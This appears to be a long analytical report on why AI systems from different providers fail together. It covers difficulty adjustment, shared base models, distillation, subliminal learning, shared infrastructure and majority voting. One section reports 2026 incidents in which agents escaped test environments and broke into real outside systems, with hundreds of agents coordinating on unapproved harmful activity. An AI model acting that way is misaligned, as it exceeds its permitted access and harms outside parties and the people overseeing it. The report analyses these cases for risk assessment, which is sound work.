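If hard questions explain why models fail together, the correlation should disappear after accounting for difficulty. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested this on the records of 395 models and 27,842 questions using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. These estimates predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Subtracting that chance from the actual result leaves a residual. Two models' residuals are correlated if the models fail together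 more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would suggest.

The median CAPA between models was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the median correlation between residuals was −0.018 after it. Zinner concludes that most joint failure in these records is consistent with shared difficulty. The two figures come from different measures and cannot be compared directly, but a median residual correlation so close to zero leaves little for other causes to explain in the typical pair of models.

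Zinner published the study as a working paper on the website Future Shock in August 2026. The released data leave out some individual results, so outsiders cannot repeat every analysis. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to compare. In Zinner's separate test of ten AI services on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 between different model families remained after the adjustment.

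In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make nearly the same adjustment and find a similar result, but interpret it more cautiously. They used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, and Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. When they let questions differ in difficulty, the correlations between models shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

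Jo and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models from Helm. These models probably share much of their design and training data, yet after the adjustment they looked almost unrelated. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. A question that all of OpenAI's models get wrong looks like a hard question unless the sample also includes other models that get it right, in which case it looks like a weakness of OpenAI's models.

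The same problem could affect any study of today's language models. If all of them have a blind spot because they learned from the same text, an adjustment for difficulty based only on their answers will count that blind spot as difficulty. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can attribute any pattern of joint failure to difficulty. Such a model could even treat the failure of a shared data centre as a very difficult case.

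They could not determine whether the Helm models fail alike for reasons other than question difficulty. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers better than they matched any type of question. They take this as evidence of real similarity. Zinner, by contrast, found almost no match between developers and the groups of models that failed together.

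Goel and colleagues asked why similarity rises with capability, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Difficulty could still explain much of the overall level of similarity, even if it doesn't explain the rise.

### Why the loss does not depend on the explanation

Adjusting for how difficult cases are helps explain why systems fail together, but the loss from a mix of systems still depends on how often they do, whatever the reason.

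In the example where 2% of cases are hard, the adjusted correlation would be zero, because the two systems fail independently on any given case, but the ordinary correlation is 0.49. Suppose a company splits 100 units of work equally between them, and each period brings only one kind of case, so that a system that fails loses its whole share. The expected shortfall in the worst 1% of periods is 75 units, but a manager who used the adjusted correlation would calculate 50.5.

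The company's best response depends on why its systems fail together. If the cause is a shared base model, replacing one of the systems could help. If the cases are hard for every system on the market, a replacement will probably fail on them too, and the company would do better to send those cases to people or limit the harm from wrong answers.

The effect of correlated failures also depends on whether similar cases arrive together. Suppose that 100 unrelated complaints come in each day and two systems each answer half. If each complaint independently has a 2% chance of being hard and a 1% chance of going wrong, whichever system handles it, the number of failures per day has the same distribution as with one system, regardless of the correlation measured on a benchmark. That correlation matters when similar cases arrive together, for example when a product recall brings in a hundred versions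 of the same difficult complaint. A benchmark can show that two systems share a weakness, but the company needs its own records to find out whether the cases that expose it arrive one at a time or all at once.

### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continued, combining several AI systems would offer less protection as the systems improved.

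Two studies from July 2026 suggest the opposite. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions that contain a misleading cue. The five pairs that failed most alike all consisted of weaker, openly available models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated from what was expected on 62 tasks. The correlation among one group of models averaged 0.90, and was still 0.84 after allowing for the difficulty of each question. The correlation between Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, was only 0.12. These studies cover newer models than the 2025 papers, but far fewer, and one unusual pair does not establish a trend.

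Faulty answer keys may explain part of the earlier finding. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the set of exam questions used for the Helm figures, contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, good models are all marked wrong for giving the right one. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so errors in the key account for a larger share of their recorded failures.

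Errors in the answer key can make models' mistakes look much more correlated than they are, especially when the models are accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 65 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models make mistakes independently of each other. If each model knows the true answer to 80% of the questions, they will give the same answer on about 58% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 98%, the figure rises to 97%.

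Audits have found that some failures models appear to share come from faults in the evaluation. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, in one image-recognition benchmark, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. Chen (2026) originally reported in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* that 67 models had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. A later audit traced 16 of these cases to faulty grading, such as an official answer that no response could match as written, and the other to an answer that had been cut short. After correction, there were no questions that all the models failed.

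Errors in the answer keys are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because Kim and colleagues also found high agreement among models that make many genuine mistakes. It is still unclear how much agreement would rise with accuracy if the keys were corrected.

Even if stronger models' failures are more correlated, the models may fail together less often. Two models that each fail on 30% of cases with a correlation of 0.3 fail together on 15.3% of cases. Two that each fail on 5% with a correlation of 0.6 fail together on 3.1%. But when one of the stronger models fails, the other also fails 62% of the time, compared with 51% for the weaker pair. A company that upgrades both of its systems could therefore be safer overall, even though the second system would succeed on a smaller share of the cases where the first fails.

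*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines a similar trade-off in software engineering. Debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Two teams that use the same tests will tend to remove the same faults and leave the ones those tests miss. AI developers who train and test their models on the same popular benchmarks could likewise leave the same faults in their models.

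### From test questions to severe failures

Benchmarks count every wrong answer equally, however much harm it would do. Tail risk depends on the few failures that do great damage, such as deleting a database or following an attacker's instructions. Models that miss the same chemistry questions on a benchmark won't necessarily share these failures.

One result in Zinner's study is closer to this kind of event. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failure became 4.3 times as common, with an uncertainty range of 3.4 to 5.9. This is a large effect, given that the study's typical correlation after adjustment was close to zero. Zinner presents it as evidence that such conflicts can make models fail together, not as an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

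Benchmarks can also miss rare flaws that systems share, because ordinary errors are much more frequent. Suppose that several systems fail independently on 20% of questions, and that a shared flaw also makes all of them fail on one question in 1,000. The flaw raises the correlation between any two systems by only 0.004, which few studies could distinguish from zero. Yet if all of a company's work on one day involved that flaw, every system it used would fail, however many it had.

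## Why do systems from different providers fail together?

Two systems from different companies can fail together because they contain the same model, learned from the same text, received the same faulty record from a customer, or depend on the same servers. Some cases are also hard for every system. Replacing one of the two with another company's system removes only some of these causes.

### The same base model

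Fine-tuning adapts a base model to a particular job by training it further. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, starting from those the original developer's training produced. Faults that the new examples don't address may well survive.

Cursor builds on Moonshot's Kimi models. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a Xinhua survey of Chinese models abroad, reports that the American company Cognition and the British company Cosine also built their main programming products on Kimi. These three providers therefore share one family of base models.

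Further training can still change a model a great deal. Harvey, an American legal AI company, spent about two months training Kimi K3 in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings to produce a model called Tenet. According to Wu, Tenet completed nearly twice as many legal tasks in full as the original and largely kept its general legal knowledge. The training therefore removed many of Kimi's failures, but if Kimi has a gap in its legal knowledge, Tenet probably has it too.

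Changing provider removes this cause only if the new provider uses a different base model. Even then, the gain may be small. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the lower correlation between model families reduced joint error by only about one percentage point, while joint error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A customer would learn more from testing the two systems side by side than from checking which base models they came from.

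### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

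If the accusation is right, a customer who divides work between Claude and a product built on Kimi may be using two systems related through training, although neither is the other's base model. That still wouldn't show how much of Claude's behaviour reached any particular Kimi model. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90% to 99%, but models that have already learned from Claude will keep what they learned.

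Distillation can also be open and legitimate. Wu reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used text from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the first round of fine-tuning for Inkling, its first open-weight model, though it did not use a Chinese base model.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher model can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured this in models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added. Two students with different designs made almost the same predictions because they had the same teacher. A customer could therefore be right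 to choose either distilled student over its undistilled version, yet gain almost nothing from using both. Language models may behave differently, but this comparison is unusually clean because each student served as its own control.

Tail risk also depends on whether rare mistakes pass from teacher to student. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied distillation in which the student writes the training text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it. With one model from the Qwen3 family, a student that already made a certain error in at least 0.11% of its samples (about one in 900) soon made it at least half as often as the teacher, while a student that had never made the error did not acquire it. A small test could easily miss an error that occurs in only 0.11% of samples.

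In the same experiments, a fault could also spread indirectly, as a side effect of fixing a different one. One student often ran past the end of a list. Its teacher didn't have that fault, but it sometimes stopped too early. Distillation from this teacher fixed the student's overruns but introduced early stopping. Distillation from a teacher with neither fault fixed the overruns without introducing early stopping. A developer who uses distillation to fix a common fault could therefore introduce a rare one without noticing.

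Changing provider removes this cause if the new system did not learn from the same teacher, but customers can rarely find out whether it did. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to detect distillation from the outside. It used adversarial prompts to expose inconsistencies in what models said about their identity, and it compared models' responses. Most of the models showed a high degree of distillation, though Claude, Doubao and Gemini were among the exceptions. Newer models have since replaced those it tested.

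### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who train a student model on a teacher's outputs can't always filter out the teacher's bad habits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the numbers often came to prefer owls too, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

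"Subliminal Learning" concludes that a teacher model can pass on a preference for owls through the numbers it generates only if the student shares its base model. The paper's explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. If the models start from different weights, training on the same numbers need not make the student prefer owls.

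Work from 2026 supports a weaker version of that claim, that a shared base makes the transfer much stronger but transfer can occur without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models, which let them vary one shared feature at a time. They gave each teacher a favourite animal, trained students on numbers it generated, and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

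| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows cover models from the Pythia family, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and OLMo models. Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, but it lost most of its strength when the base models differed.

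A shared base model doesn't guarantee that a teacher's hidden traits will transfer to a student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When the researchers restricted training to a very small set of adjustments, a common way to save money, it did so 87% of the time. They had expected such restrictions to limit the influence of hidden traits.

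Using different base models offers less protection when the student receives more than numbers. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a separate comparison of small models, students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. Developers have these probabilities for their own models and for open-weight ones, but rarely for a competitor's closed model. Other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary written answers, even after filtering. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in that text, so better filters might help.

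Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and Tang and colleagues used mainly very small models. The experiments show that deleting the obvious signs of a trait isn't enough to make a student independent of its teacher, but they don't measure how often dangerous faults have passed between commercial systems this way.

### The same text and the same approved answers

Developers with no business connection train on much of the same public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examined what four model families produce about the world's writing systems and found that all four overstated and understated the same things. The models came from competing organisations and differed in design and training method, so the study attributes the shared bias to the web text they had in common. That is plausible, but a firmer test would need a model trained on different text.

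*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't test them. Some of the correlation would appear even among excellent forecasters. If three models each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, even though 10% may have been the right estimate.

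The web also contains more and more text that models wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether training on such text does more harm to one model or to several. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part and wrote new text. They then pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it among the copies for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds.

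The single model did best at first because it was trained on all the text, but it soon deteriorated. Using four models gave the best average performance over all ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly, since each had little training text, and then improved. The advantage of several models remained when the researchers replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round, and grew when they used larger models and more data.

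That supports variety among AI developers, but it doesn't show that the models failed independently. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real text on average, not whether they made the same mistakes. Every round mixed all the models' text together, so each model could pick up the others' errors. The group could in principle have become more alike even while improving on average.

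After initial training, developers usually collect ratings of a model's answers and train it to give the kind that people approve of. If the raters at two companies both prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", both models may learn to hide uncertainty. There is limited evidence on whether such training makes models more alike. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found more signs of copying in base models than in fine-tuned ones, and suggests that this further training can make models less alike.

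Adding a provider that trains on the same web and rewards the same kind of answer removes neither cause of correlated failure. Customers can't inspect the training, but they can compare outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. They then subtracted the reduction that the answers' length and mix of characters would explain. The remainder reflects similarities in how the models compose their answers.

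Models with less of this shared structure chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks in the study. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers controlled for structure, so two systems can offer quite different ideas and still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with fixed answers and left AI agents to later work.

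### The same corrupted record

Even systems with nothing in common can fail together if a customer gives them the same bad information. For instance, Ang and colleagues describe an investment process with 44 agents in which every forecasting agent relies on the same classification of the economy.

Shared instructions can cause errors to occur together even within one system. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern in which questions a model got wrong together when it answered each one independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt, or the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). A company that uses one set of instructions for all its work may therefore get many errors at once instead of scattered ones, whichever provider it uses.

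*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested the effect of shared inputs across eight AI services. Each task contained a corrupted piece of information, which the service had to notice, identify and replace with the correct version in a set format. In one condition, all eight services received the same corruption, and in the other, each received one drawn separately from the same pool. The comparison covered 1,677 tasks, including arithmetic and extracting facts from text.

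Systems could fail together more often when they all receive the same corruption than when each receives a separate draw. Suppose half the corruptions in the pool make every system fail and the other half make none fail. Each system fails half the time either way. But two systems both fail half the time when they share a corruption, and only a quarter of the time with separate draws, because often only one of them draws a corruption that makes it fail.

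Zinner's results moved in that direction, but much less. The first three rows of the table divide the tasks by how many of the eight services failed.

| | Separate corruptions | Same corruption | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to three failed | 30.35% | 31.01% | +0.66 |
| Four to seven failed | 65.06% | 62.01% | −3.05 |
| All eight failed | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 |
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 |

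The average barely changed, but tasks moved from the middle group to both ends. This is roughly a mean-preserving spread, which makes a loss riskier for anyone who dislikes risk. If a company divided a batch of similarly corrupted records equally among the eight services, its average loss would be about the same in both conditions, but it would lose the whole batch about 1.5 times as often when the corruption was shared. The match is only approximate because the average rose slightly and the groups are too broad to show that the integral condition holds at every threshold.

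The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the result. Zinner weighted the tasks differently from the plan and skipped a check that was due before data collection, which the data later failed. The comparisons of the average and of all-eight failure came after the planned analysis, and the uncertainty range for the change in the average includes zero. A service counted as failing if it did not make the exact repair, even if it answered the task correctly. For wrong final answers, the evidence that failures became more concentrated was too weak to rule out no change.

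A customer can't remove this cause by changing provider, since both conditions used the same eight services and differed only in their inputs. Checking the record before any system sees it, or giving each system a separate source of information, would help more.

### The same infrastructure

On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The models themselves were working. According to Cloudflare, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded the software's limit, which caused the software to fail. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

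As an example of the common-shock model, suppose two AI services each go down 1% of the time because of independent faults of their own, and a network they both depend on goes down 0.1% of the time. Both services are then down at once about 0.11% of the time, and the network causes roughly nine tenths of that. With a third service on the same network, all three would still be down at once about 0.10% of the time.

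Changing provider removes a shared cause of failure only if the new provider relies on different networks, data centres and login services. These dependencies are not always obvious. For example, a fault in Google's cloud could interrupt both Siri and Google's own assistant. The customer's own equipment can also cause a shared failure, because a company that reaches all its AI services through one piece of software will lose them all when that software fails.

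An outage usually does a different kind of harm from a wrong answer. Customers notice it quickly, and much of the work can wait, so a backup has a good chance of helping unless the same fault disables it too.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real outside systems during security tests, in which developers give models hacking tasks to see what they can do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tieman and Markou describe hundreds of agents coordinating on harmful activity that no operator had approved, with few refusals. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked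 another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents are closer to the failures that determine tail risk than wrong answers on a benchmark are. They show that models from four providers can fail in the same severe way, so switching to another provider in this group would not rule out such a failure. They also point to a cause outside the models. In Anthropic's cases, the harm required both a model that continued recklessly and a test environment that it could get out of. A company that gives agents from several providers the same broad permissions would give them all the same opportunity to cause harm.

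The Hugging Face case involves one provider. The agents were nearly identical and influenced one another, so their hundreds of failures are closer to one large event than to hundreds of independent ones.

This evidence is not enough to calculate the correlation between providers' failures. That calculation would require each model's failure rate and the rate at which different models fail on the same test or in the same period. The incidents happened in different tests at different times, and a list of break-ins leaves out the tests that ended without one. The conclusion could change completely depending on the models' failure rates. Suppose each of the four providers ran 1,000 tests. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking out in each test, all four providers would almost certainly have at least one incident, even if their failures were independent. If the chance were one in 100,000, independent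 failures would produce incidents at all four with a probability of about one in 100 million, and a common cause would be by far the better explanation.

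## What happens when several AI systems work on the same task?

When three AI systems handle every case and the majority decides, the company loses nothing if only one system fails. Voting can therefore lower the average loss, which dividing work among equally reliable systems never does. But voting can also raise the average loss, and the dominance theorem guarantees neither outcome because it covers only divided work.

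### How a vote can be worse than one system

Take three systems, where each pair fails together with probability *q* and all three fail together with probability *t*. Suppose that systems that fail together give the same wrong answer. Adding the probabilities for the three pairs counts each triple failure three times, so

P(majority fails) = 3*q* − 2*t*

Suppose three systems decide by majority vote, and each fails in 1% of periods. The vote fails in 0.03% of periods if their failures are independent, but in 1% if their failures are identical, because the second and third systems then do not reduce the risk.

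Identical failures are the worst case when systems divide the work, but not when they vote. Suppose three systems fail only in pairs, and each pair fails together in 0.5% of periods. Each system still fails in 1% of periods, but a majority vote fails in 1.5%. If each period has 100 units of work, dividing it equally loses 66.7 units in each of those failure periods, or 1 unit per period on average. This is safer than using one system, which has the same average loss but loses all 100 units when it fails. A vote also loses all 100 units when it fails, and its average loss is higher, at 1.5 units per period.

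The company can't detect this from correlation alone. Every pair in the example has a correlation of 0.49, but if a common shock produced the same correlation, the third system would nearly always fail along with the other two, and the vote would fail in only about 0.5% of periods.

A majority vote among leading models was more accurate than the average model in one test and less accurate in another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On a safety dataset, the judges averaged 71% and their majority was right 68% of the time. The correlation between their errors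 was similar in the two tests, at 0.56 and 0.60.

If a question has more than two possible answers, systems that all get it wrong may give different wrong answers, and the lack of a majority at least serves as a warning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found little such protection. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

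### When more voters help

Adding systems to the vote helps only on cases where most systems get the answer right. In each row below, every system fails on 1% of all cases, and the systems fail independently on any given case.

| Share of cases that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard case | Vote of three fails | Very large vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% | Almost never |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% | Almost never |
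| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1.12% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a vote fails in situations where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, however many voters there are. For divided work, any positive correlation sets a minimum below which the variance cannot fall. A vote can avoid a minimum failure rate despite some correlation, as in the second row, provided that no case is hard enough to mislead most of the voters.

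Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the floor for a model in which a shared factor, following a bell curve, makes all the voters more or less likely to err. If each voter is right with probability *a*, which is above one half, an endlessly large majority vote fails with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*) / √*ρ*)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden scores that decide the votes, which is higher than the correlation between the failures. Li and Hai estimated *ρ* from 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. It averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. At that value, if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority would still be wrong at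 least 13.9% of the time, however many voters the company added.

Asking the same model again helped even less. In Li and Hai's data, repeated votes by one model had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, and combining three of them reduced the average loss by 0.001.

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers can also concentrate errors on particular questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 difficult science questions 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively, because a model that usually gets a question wrong will get it wrong more consistently after a vote. If a hundred versions of such a question arrived on the same day, a model that answered each one once might get some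 right, but with voting it could get nearly all of them wrong.

A company also has to compare a vote among several systems with the best single system it could have used. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 88.3%. The vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best group of four, picked after the results were known, reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost. Choosing dissimilar models can help. Tieman and Markou found that such groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten of their benchmarks.

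### N-version programming

In N-version programming, a software engineering method, separate teams write versions of the same program. All the versions run on every input, and the majority output is used. If the versions failed independently, three ordinary ones could be far more reliable together than any of them alone.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar echoes whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

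Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the programs had failed independently.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but not N-version programming itself. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) later used the same data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* to calculate what voting would have achieved. The average program failed on 698 inputs per million, while a vote among three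 programs failed on an average of 37. Voting can therefore correct many failures even when they are far from independent.

### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five agent systems with 23 models between them, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

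Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues then calculated the results of all 17,296 possible three-program votes.

| Failures per million inputs | Single program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
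| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

The large fall in the tail depends on one program. With only 48 programs, the 99th percentile is interpolated between the two worst. The worst, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all failures in the set. Without it, a single program would average about 173 failures and a vote about 123, so voting would cut failures by about 29% instead of 66%.

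Using several programs lets the others outvote a bad one, but a company could get this benefit more cheaply by running more tests. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

The human programs gained much more from voting. Littlewood and colleagues found that, with the worst program removed from Knight and Leveson's set, voting cut the average from 354 failures per million to 32. By the usual measure of dependence, the human programs should have gained less, since joint failures were ten times as common as expected among them and not quite four times among the AI ones. But that measure gives the same weight to an input on which two programs fail as to one on which eighteen fail, and a vote of three is much more likely to go wrong on the second.

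### The mistake that voting could not remove

Most of the AI programs' joint failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead found the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger.

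For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake uses the larger circle, so it wrongly answers no when asked whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several agent systems. Students in the original experiment also made geometry mistakes, and more than one forgot a way three points can lie on a straight line.

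The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, any vote that includes at least two of those 18 fails on all 419, which is true of 5,406 votes, or 31% of the total. Another 11,844 votes never fail, and the few others fail on only a handful of inputs. Voting therefore removes either all of the shared mistake or none of it, depending on which programs the company chose.

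Adding more voters would help here, but slowly. The mistake would win 27% of votes among five programs. In a vote of all 48, the 30 programs without the mistake would outvote the 18 with it. If 30 programs had contained the mistake instead, larger votes would have made it more likely to win.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification can't show how often such mistakes are widespread. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. They counted a remaining solution, or a vote of several, as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

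The average solution was correct 88% of the time, a vote among three solutions 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that votes of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and votes of five 44%. When all the solutions came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped. Votes among solutions from the most reliable pair of models were correct 97% of the time, less often than GPT-OSS alone (98%).

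The baseline treats every test for a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing gain may be due to some tests being harder than others, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The company misses out on that gain whatever the cause.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On a scale where 0 means independence, the average score for a pair of solutions was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Much of that increase occurs because the score is the correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The correlation itself rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. These figures cover only solutions that failed at least one test.

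Even a modest rise in correlation matters for tail risk, because unusual inputs can arrive together. For one programming problem, many solutions used a method that worked on small inputs but ran out of time on large ones. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions with this fault, while the strongest models avoided it. A company that combined several such programs by vote might see no trouble for months and then have them all fail on its busiest day. A correlation measured on ordinary days would underestimate that risk.

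### Do the results show dominance?

The two studies' results are closer than they look from the headline figures. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, a vote of three lowered the failure rate from 12% to 10%, a relative reduction of about 17%. In Ron and colleagues' data, the reduction was about 29% without the worst program. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough.

Ron and colleagues report enough to go beyond the mean. Suppose a company doesn't know which programs are good and picks either one program or three at random. The loss is the number of failures per million inputs. If 18 programs share the 419 failures, the comparison is:

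| | One random program | Vote of three random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failures | 44% | 32% |
| Chance of at least 419 failures | 40% | 31% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 failures | 2% | 0 |

The vote is no more likely than the single program to exceed any given number of failures, so it dominates in the strict, first-order sense. This result is specific to these 48 programs and one specification, and does not follow from the theorem. The vote also does not dominate a well-chosen program. A company that could run a million tests would pick one of the 27 programs that never failed, and no vote could improve on zero failures.

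Nogueira and colleagues report only average failure rates. That is enough for a company with a single problem to solve, because the outcome is either success or failure and the probability of failure fully describes the risk. A company with hundreds of problems a day also needs to know how many votes go wrong on the same day, which the average doesn't show. Voting could lower the average failure rate and still make bad days worse, as Bahuguna's results suggest, so these figures show only a lower average.

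### When some failures cost more than others

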